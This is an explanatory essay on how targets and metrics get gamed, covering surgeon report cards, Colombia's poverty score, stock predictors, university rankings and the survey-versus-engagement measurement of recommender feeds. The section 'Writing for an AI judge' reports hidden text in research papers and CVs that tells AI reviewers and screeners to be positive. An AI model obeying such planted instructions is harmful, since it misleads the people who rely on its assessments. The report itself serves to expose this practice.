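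In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added the rates of individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but they could use only what was in the records, and a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more than the records contain.

Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients whose records look alike. Eighty are fairly strong, and 1 per cent of them will die if they have surgery. The other 20 are frail, and 10 per cent of them will die if they have surgery, compared with 20 per cent if they don't.

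| Surgeon's choice | Deaths after surgery | Published death rate | Deaths among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 2.8 | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| Refuse the frail patients | 0.8 | 1.0% | 4.8 |

The surgeon looks almost three times as good by refusing the people who most need the operation.

Researchers have to follow the patients surgeons turn away to detect this. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied two groups of elderly Americans between 1987 and 1994: those who had heart attacks and those who had bypass surgery. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. The researchers measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the previous year, and compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

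After the report cards came in, bypass patients in the two states were about 4 to 5 per cent less ill on this measure, relative to the trend elsewhere. Heart attack patients as a whole were no healthier. The number of bypasses rose, but only among patients who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Among those who had been in hospital, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Deaths among these sicker patients rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in another.

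The report cards also had a benefit, as sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues still judged that the cards did more harm than good in the short run. Earlier studies had credited New York's report card with dramatic improvements, but they looked only at people who had the operation, which is the same mistake as trusting the 1 per cent in the example. Dranove and colleagues' data end in 1994, so they can't show whether weaker surgeons improved later.

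### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombian municipalities interviewed poorer households about their housing, schooling, income and family, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, people with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people.

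At first many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before local elections. Some time after July 1997 the central government explained the formula to municipal officials. From 1998 there were far fewer scores just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew in later years.

As an audit, Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain. They found no jump at 47, so a change in the economy couldn't explain the bunching.

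The researchers also found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31.

Interviewers could not plausibly have seen 45,000 people in one day and found them all equally poor, so officials, rather than families hiding a television, must have organised at least some of the gaming. The drop at 47 was also larger where mayoral elections were closer. This fits the theory that politicians were buying votes, though places with close elections may also differ from others in other ways.

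Whoever filled in these forms could choose the exact result, like the New York teachers who adjusted exam marks. Borrowers have less control over their credit scores, which they can try to raise but can't set exactly.

### Forecasts that investors read

Financial researchers have published many ways to predict which shares will do well. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For each, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares forecast to do best and betting against the fifth forecast to do worst.

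| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Covered by the original study | 0.58% |
| After the study's data end, before publication | 0.40% |
| After publication | 0.26% |

The middle period helps to separate luck from adaptation. Researchers tend to publish relationships that looked strong in their data, and some of that strength is chance, so returns should fall even if no investor reads the paper. McLean and Pontiff found that, compared with each predictor's earlier record, returns were 26 per cent lower in the middle period and 58 per cent lower after publication. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor and traded on it. The share could be larger, since some investors read drafts before publication.

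If many people buy the shares a predictor ranks highly, the price rises straight away and leaves less to gain later. Returns fell less among shares that are costly or risky to trade, as this explanation implies. Nobody has falsified anything, and the new prices may be more accurate than the old ones. The predictor weakens because investors have learned from it, which is a problem only for people who still rely on the old figures.

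Britain's money supply is a less clear case. Bevan and Hood connect Goodhart's law with the failure of monetary targets in the 1980s, several years after the law was formulated. The government had announced targets for M3, the broad measure of money, to control inflation. M3 overshot them, yet inflation fell. The link between the two had plainly broken down, but the government had also removed controls on banks and on moving money abroad, and the country had been through a deep recession. Without a comparable economy that had no target, the target's effect can't be separated from the effects of these other changes.

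### University rankings and the cobra bounty

Many American universities treat their place in the *US News* rankings as a target. The blog Experimental History, whose author taught at Columbia University, describes how Columbia reached joint second place while reporting false figures. The university claimed that 96.5 per cent of its teaching staff were full-time, when the true share was probably about 74 per cent.

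Other tactics were legal. Some universities capped classes at 19 students because the ranking rewarded classes of under 20. Northeastern University encouraged people to apply so that it could reject more of them and look more selective. It rose from 162nd to 98th around the tenure of a president who had his researchers work out the ranking's formula. The essay is a polemic, but it shows one way to detect manipulation. *US News* listed 69 institutions that had admitted to errors within three years, and nearly all the errors were flattering, whereas honest mistakes would have gone in both directions.

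The most famous story about a target is the bounty on cobras in colonial India. The German economist Horst Siebert popularised it in a 2001 book, but there seems to be no good contemporary evidence for it. A similar story from Hanoi is better documented. The historian Michael Vann found in French colonial archives that after the city paid for rats' tails in 1902, officials noticed live rats without tails and discovered that people were breeding rats.

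### Writing for an AI judge

People have also begun to game AI judges. In July 2025 the Japanese news organisation Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors had used white or tiny text to tell any AI reviewer to be positive. One author defended this as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI when they weren't supposed to.

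The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that some job applicants were hiding instructions for AI screening tools in their CVs. The recruitment company ManpowerGroup said it found hidden text in about a tenth of the CVs it scanned with AI.

Hidden text is pure gaming, because a human reader sees the same paper or CV as before. The reports give the number of attempts but not how many worked. Hidden text is also easy to detect, but a company would find it much harder to spot applicants who, like Goergen's participants, present themselves as more analytical because they expect an AI to prefer it.

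### Why some targets did better

People responded to these targets in different ways, and often in several ways at once.

| Case | Gaming the record | Real change | Choosing who gets measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| School tests | Teachers changed answers | Pupils made some lasting gains | Schools put more pupils in special education |
| English health targets | Staff rewrote times and relabelled trolleys | Waits fell, but some follow-up care suffered | Ambulance services decided which calls were urgent |
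| Surgery report cards | None found in this study | Sicker patients went more often to teaching hospitals | Surgeons avoided sicker patients |
| Colombia's poverty score | Officials altered or invented answers | None found | Politicians timed interviews for elections |
| Stock predictors | None | Prices adjusted | None |
| University rankings | Universities reported false figures | Some classes shrank slightly | Universities sought applicants to reject |

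Choosing who gets measured is usually gaming, but it can also change real outcomes for the worse. Surgeons who avoid sicker patients can improve their figures without operating any better. In New York and Pennsylvania, sicker heart attack patients fared worse after the report cards were introduced.

England's waiting-time targets probably did better because patients care about the wait itself, so the targets came close to following Davies's advice. Patients also know how long they waited, so surveying them can reveal whether a hospital has lied about its waiting times. Propper and colleagues suggested that targets may work where people widely agree that performance has to improve.

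In other cases, a measure close to the goal wasn't enough. Patients care about surviving surgery, but a surgeon's death rate depends on which patients the surgeon agrees to treat. People waiting for an ambulance care how quickly it arrives, but the ambulance services recorded their own response times. So it also seems to matter who controls the record and who decides which cases count. This is a guess from a handful of cases that differ in many other ways, including how much money was attached to the target.

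### Secret, rotating and multiple measures

Colombia's scores bunched at 47 only after officials learned the formula, which supports keeping such formulas secret. In the Kenyan experiment, too, people did less damage to a formula they couldn't see. But Colombian politicians still held interviews before elections while the formula was secret. When the government did share it, the first to learn it were the officials who processed the forms, who were also best placed to cheat.

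Another remedy is to keep results private, but this can reduce surgeons' incentive to improve as well as their incentive to refuse frail patients. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes from two studies that report cards affect the selection of patients only when they are public, but also that they improve quality only when they are public.

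Secrecy is also unfair to people whom the measure gets wrong. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) imagine a state that grants driving licences according to predicted accident risk. Teenagers who are refused can appeal, but not effectively, because nobody can tell them what counted against them. A poor Colombian family with a mistaken score of 48 would have the same problem. Wang and colleagues argue that whoever builds or uses such a system should have to justify it, instead of leaving others to show that it does harm.

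Bevan and Hood propose a compromise in which inspectors publish their procedures in advance and their results afterwards, but nobody knows beforehand exactly what they will check or when. Similarly, drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on. The proposal keeps more accountability than a secret formula, though Bevan and Hood didn't test it on hospitals.

Rotating questions makes it harder to prepare for a narrow test. The national test used to check Texas's results gives each pupil only a sample from a large pool of questions, so drilling a few of them gains little. Sampling also means the test produces no scores for individual pupils or schools. It can show whether Texas is improving, but it can't be used to decide who graduates. Pupils would have reason to complain if it were, because some would have had harder questions than others.

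Chicago's data suggest that new exam questions do little to stop teachers who alter the answer sheets afterwards. Teachers there cheated no more when the city reused an old version of the exam than when it brought in a new one. Cheating was 65 per cent less likely in classes that combined two grades, and so sat two versions of the exam at once, probably because changing the answers took more work. Daniel Koretz, a testing expert quoted in Nonpartisan Education, wrote in 2020 that there had been only a few serious efforts to redesign tests to resist score inflation, and that they hadn't affected practice.

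Adding more measures does not always prevent gaming. England's star ratings drew on about 50 measures, yet a 2004 study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory, a second measure discourages gaming only if honest work is the easiest way to raise both. A target for follow-up appointments might have protected the eye patients, but the hospital could then have cut back on something else that nobody measured. Each extra measure also takes staff time to record, and combining 50 of them into a single rating makes it hard for the public to see why a hospital is being punished.

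An audit measure avoids some of these problems because rewards don't have to depend on it, but someone has to want to know the result. Bevan and Hood point out that English ministers had little reason to look for gaming that would spoil their good news, and nobody systematically audited the figures behind the star ratings. School officials in Chicago did want to know, and they used the retests to discipline teachers, principals and other staff. The retest then had consequences too, but a supervised exam is hard to falsify, so the remaining ways to do well on it are to teach the pupils or to drill them.

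## Surveys: can asking people replace watching them?

Patient surveys in England helped show how far hospitals had exaggerated their waiting-time figures. A company that distrusts its data on clicks and viewing hours could likewise ask users what they want, or how they feel after using its product. Whether this works depends on why behaviour is misleading, and on how people answer once someone's pay or policy depends on their answers.

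### One user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can make its users worse off even when it is trying to please them. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, although the guest was hoping that someone would take it away.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long. The model treats the reflective self's interests as the user's real interests, which is a choice about which self's preferences count.

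Three quantities describe the content:

- **Value (v):** what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **Span (q):** the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- **Moreishness (p):** the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to the next one.

If the time each item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere, the averages for a visit are:

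items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit = (v − 1) ÷ (1 − q) − p ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the extra items the user viewed after the reflective self wanted to stop. The user stays away if the benefit would be negative.

Suppose that v is 3, and that a company tries three changes to its feed.

| Feed | Items wanted | Extra items | Total viewed | Benefit |
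|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Less moreish (p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More moreish (p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Longer-lasting interest (q = 0.9) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |

A company that judged the changes by how much people watched would reject the less moreish feed, even though it is better for users than the original. It also couldn't tell the last two feeds apart, even though one is nearly worthless to users and the other is the best of the four. If it then raised p to 0.95, the user would expect 19 extra items and a benefit of −9, and would quit. The company would see viewing climb steadily and then drop to zero.

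Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad. If v were 3 + p, with q still at 0.8, users would benefit most when p was about 0.55. But viewing would keep rising until p reached about 0.94, where the benefit would be zero.

The amount people watch can be a misleading measure of what they gain, even when they don't watch on impulse. Suppose someone learns to fix a tap from two short videos worth 6 each. After subtracting 1 per video for their time, they gain 10. If it takes five rambling videos worth 2 each, they gain only 5 but watch more than twice as many.

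### What people want to want

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, makes a related philosophical argument, using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as wanting to be free of that craving. Brown argues that people are less able to be themselves when they act against the desires they endorse on reflection, and that feeds based on their behaviour frustrate those desires by design.

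Suppose someone stops scrolling and watches a video for twelve seconds. They may enjoy videos like it, or a flashy opening may have caught their attention even though they think the whole genre is a waste of time. They may have watched because they hated it, or their spouse may have started talking to them. The feed records twelve seconds in every case. Brown cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that preferences can't be inferred from choices alone. Someone watching a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack. A feed that served second-order desires would therefore almost certainly have to ask people about them.

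Some behaviour does reveal second-order desires, however. Brown describes an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Seventy-eight per cent set limits and still used them in the final weeks without being paid to, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Setting the limits showed that these people wanted to use their phones less. Brown's argument is therefore strong against clicks and viewing time but weaker against behavioural evidence in general.

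Another drawback of asking is that people can only request what they already know they want. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. If Netflix had first asked her what she wanted to watch, she might never have seen those series. Brown suggests telling users what pattern the system has found and asking whether they want more of the same.

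### Young adults and the news they say they want

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared what young Americans said they wanted with what they did. Participants first had one minute, with a timer on the screen, to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Some posts came from reliable sources and others from unreliable or highly partisan ones. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed.

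Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but were no more likely to engage with them. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had led to a great many similar ones.

In interviews, 20 people aged 19 to 24 each designed a news feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants chose from 15 posts and explained their choices. The researchers then showed them the same posts ranked by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top, and they resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying.

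Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. A survey would record that these two wanted quality, but their answers couldn't be relied on to identify which sources had it.

The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one. They counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that type of content no more than one coin, so a single careless reaction could be enough. The two tasks differed in timing as well as in the question, since people reacted against the clock but had time to think about the coins. Some may also have given the answer that made them look better. The researchers tried to reduce this by having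 people design a feed for a fictional person, but people may choose differently for themselves. The interviews are better evidence of how people reason about a good feed than of what they would enjoy using every day.

### When the answers become the target

Nobody's job depended on how Kim's participants spent their coins. In *Happiness and public choice*, Frey and Stutzer (2010) considered what would happen if a government made its citizens' reported happiness the goal of policy. Both economists are enthusiastic about measuring happiness, but predicted the measure would deteriorate in two ways.

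Governments would manipulate happiness figures, as they have manipulated other statistics. Some have lowered the official unemployment rate by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. Several European countries used accounting tricks to meet the limit on budget deficits for joining the single currency. Happiness figures would be easier to manipulate in one respect, because a government could pick the most flattering of many measures. Citizens would also misreport how happy they were once they realised that their answers influenced policy.

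Frey and Gallus (2013) conclude in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* that a national happiness index can't be trusted once it becomes a policy goal. *Happiness and Public Policies* (2022) adds that constitutional rules could reduce the distortions but not eliminate them.

The examples are about unemployment and deficits, so for happiness this remains a prediction. The part about citizens is also less convincing than the part about governments. In a survey of 10,000 people, someone who answers 0 instead of 8 lowers the average by only 0.0008, so a person acting alone has little reason to lie. Moving the average would take an organised campaign of the kind Campbell feared. A government has much more control, because an official who chooses the questions can affect every answer at once. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, an earlier chapter by Frey and Stutzer (2008), notes that answers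 can depend on the wording and order of the questions, the scale and the respondent's mood that day.

A government could also raise the index without anyone lying. Frey and Stutzer imagine one that first lowers people's material hopes so that they will appreciate whatever they get later, and another that hands out a "happiness pill". The index can't settle whether to allow such policies, so Frey and Stutzer would leave that decision to citizens when they agree on a constitution.

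#### Pressure for perfect scores

Businesses have attached rewards to survey answers for years. Jones, who worked at car dealerships for 12 years, explains in *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores* that a salesperson's pay, and possibly their job, can depend on perfect tens, so some plead with customers for them. Vivek Astvansh, who teaches at a business school in Indiana, told the Los Angeles Times (2020) that a car salesperson had offered him free floor mats.

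The car website TrueDelta surveyed buyers about these questionnaires. Of those who had completed one, 36 per cent gave perfect scores throughout and another 52 per cent gave above-average scores. Some who hadn't completed one said they felt they would have had to give perfect scores and didn't want to. The results therefore leave out some of the less satisfied customers.

Most buyers may have been content, so high scores don't prove that anyone cheated. According to the market-research magazine Quirk's, customers reported attempts to influence their answers in about 45 per cent of cases, and most of these attempts were mild. Some dealers asked for a chance to fix any problems before the survey arrived. If they then fixed them, the higher score reflected a real change.

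Stronger evidence comes from an online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming. The average rating that employers gave workers rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33 to 85 per cent. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) asked whether the work had improved or employers' standards had fallen.

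For a time the platform also asked employers for a private rating, which neither the worker nor future employers would see. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 per cent gave four or more stars in public. Employers who called the work "terrible" in written comments gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Filippas and colleagues estimate that more than half of the rise in public ratings over six years was inflation, and that better work or a better marketplace explains the rest.

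After ten months, the platform began showing future employers each worker's average private rating. It released the ratings in batches, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given which. The private ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Employers still had little reason to fear retaliation, so the most likely explanation is that they didn't want to damage a worker's prospects.

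The platform didn't randomise this change, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. The question stayed the same, and the answers changed once they had consequences. Inflation also leads to more inflation, because when nearly everyone has five stars, a four-star rating does more damage and employers become less willing to give one.

The same thing wouldn't necessarily happen to happiness surveys, because admitting to being unhappy doesn't usually harm a particular worker. But it could happen if the answers were used to judge someone the respondent knows. For example, pupils who like their teacher might report being happier if they knew the government ranked schools by their answers.

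### Getting used to things

Honest answers can also mislead, because people get used to many changes in their circumstances, a process psychologists call habituation. Frey and Stutzer cite research in which average life satisfaction fell after a moderate disability and almost fully recovered within two years, although people with severe disabilities recovered only partly. After a pay rise, two thirds or more of the gain in satisfaction disappears within about a year, as people come to expect a higher income.

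Suppose a woman rates her life 8 out of 10 before an injury, 5 just after it and 7 two years later. She may have become nearly as satisfied as she was before, through habituation. Or she may feel no better than when she said 5, but use the numbers differently because she now compares herself with other patients, which is called **scale recalibration**. The three ratings alone can't distinguish the two. Ratings of a feed could have the same problem. If the feed slowly gets worse, users may keep giving it four stars because they have forgotten how good it used to be.

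One partial remedy is to ask people to rate briefly described fictional lives as well as their own. If the woman now gives a description 7 when she would once have given it 5, she is using the scale differently. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues used this method in 2004 to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the same fictional people.

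Habituation is harder to deal with because a survey answer may be accurate. Frey and Stutzer raise two questions that better measurement wouldn't answer. Should a court award less money to an accident victim who adapts well than to one who doesn't, for the same injury? Should people with expensive expectations pay less tax because taxes make them more miserable?

### Wanting only what is within reach

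**Adaptive preferences** form when people stop wanting what they can't have without noticing why. The philosopher Jon Elster described them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning through experience that something isn't worth having. The fox would probably want the grapes again if it could reach them, whereas someone who had tasted them and found them sour would not.

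Sen applied the idea to poverty, arguing that people deprived for a long time often adjust their hopes to what seems possible. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the area. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued similarly in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that women who have never been treated as equals may not complain of unfair treatment. Both concluded that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can read or get enough to eat, as well as how satisfied they say they are.

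Letting officials dismiss satisfied answers as adapted risks paternalism, because they may substitute their own idea of a good life for that of the people surveyed. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected to treating disabled people's contentment as a symptom of lowered expectations. Doing so assumes that being disabled is worse than not being disabled, which their testimony disputes. Uma Narayan made a related point about women who wear the veil in conservative communities. Many dislike parts of the custom but accept it in return for things they value, so they are bargaining within limited options and haven't been duped.

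These replies show that contentment in hard circumstances doesn't prove that someone's preferences are adaptive. They don't make the survey near Calcutta more reliable, because a doctor can check whether a widow is ill. When there is no such check, one could give people more options and see whether their answers change, as Elster's contrast suggests. For example, a company could offer users a different feed for a month and then ask which they prefer. But a month may be long enough to create a new taste, so the result wouldn't prove that the old taste was imposed on them.

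### Surveys as a check

Companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement data can be trusted. A company can rely more on its behavioural data if changes that increase viewing also tend to increase satisfaction, and should rely on those data less if satisfaction tends to fall.

Surveys can also estimate how moreish a feed is. In the worked example, users viewed 9 items but wanted only 5. The 4 extra items equal p ÷ (1 − p), so p is 0.8. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making this gap the new target. Someone who never opens the app views no unwanted items, so a company could close the gap by driving everyone away.

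Keeping the answers separate from pay would remove one reason to distort them. In *10s Are Good*, the consultancy Bain & Company, which has its own customer-survey system, calls linking frontline pay to scores "the first mistake". Astvansh recommends taking responsibility for the survey away from whoever makes the sale. Neither measure would have stopped ratings from inflating on the work platform, where nobody paid employers to give good ratings. There it mattered who could see the answers and what they could do with them. A company could survey a small random sample and hide individual answers from the staff they are about, though a manager who expects a bad result may still try to influence it.

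Frey and Stutzer support publishing national happiness figures as long as governments don't try to maximise them. They would like several indicators, broken down by region, so that voters can compare places and argue about why they differ. Researchers could also use the figures to study which institutions, such as direct votes on laws, leave people more satisfied.

None of these precautions would catch a preference shift, since readers whose tastes a feed had changed could still honestly report being satisfied.
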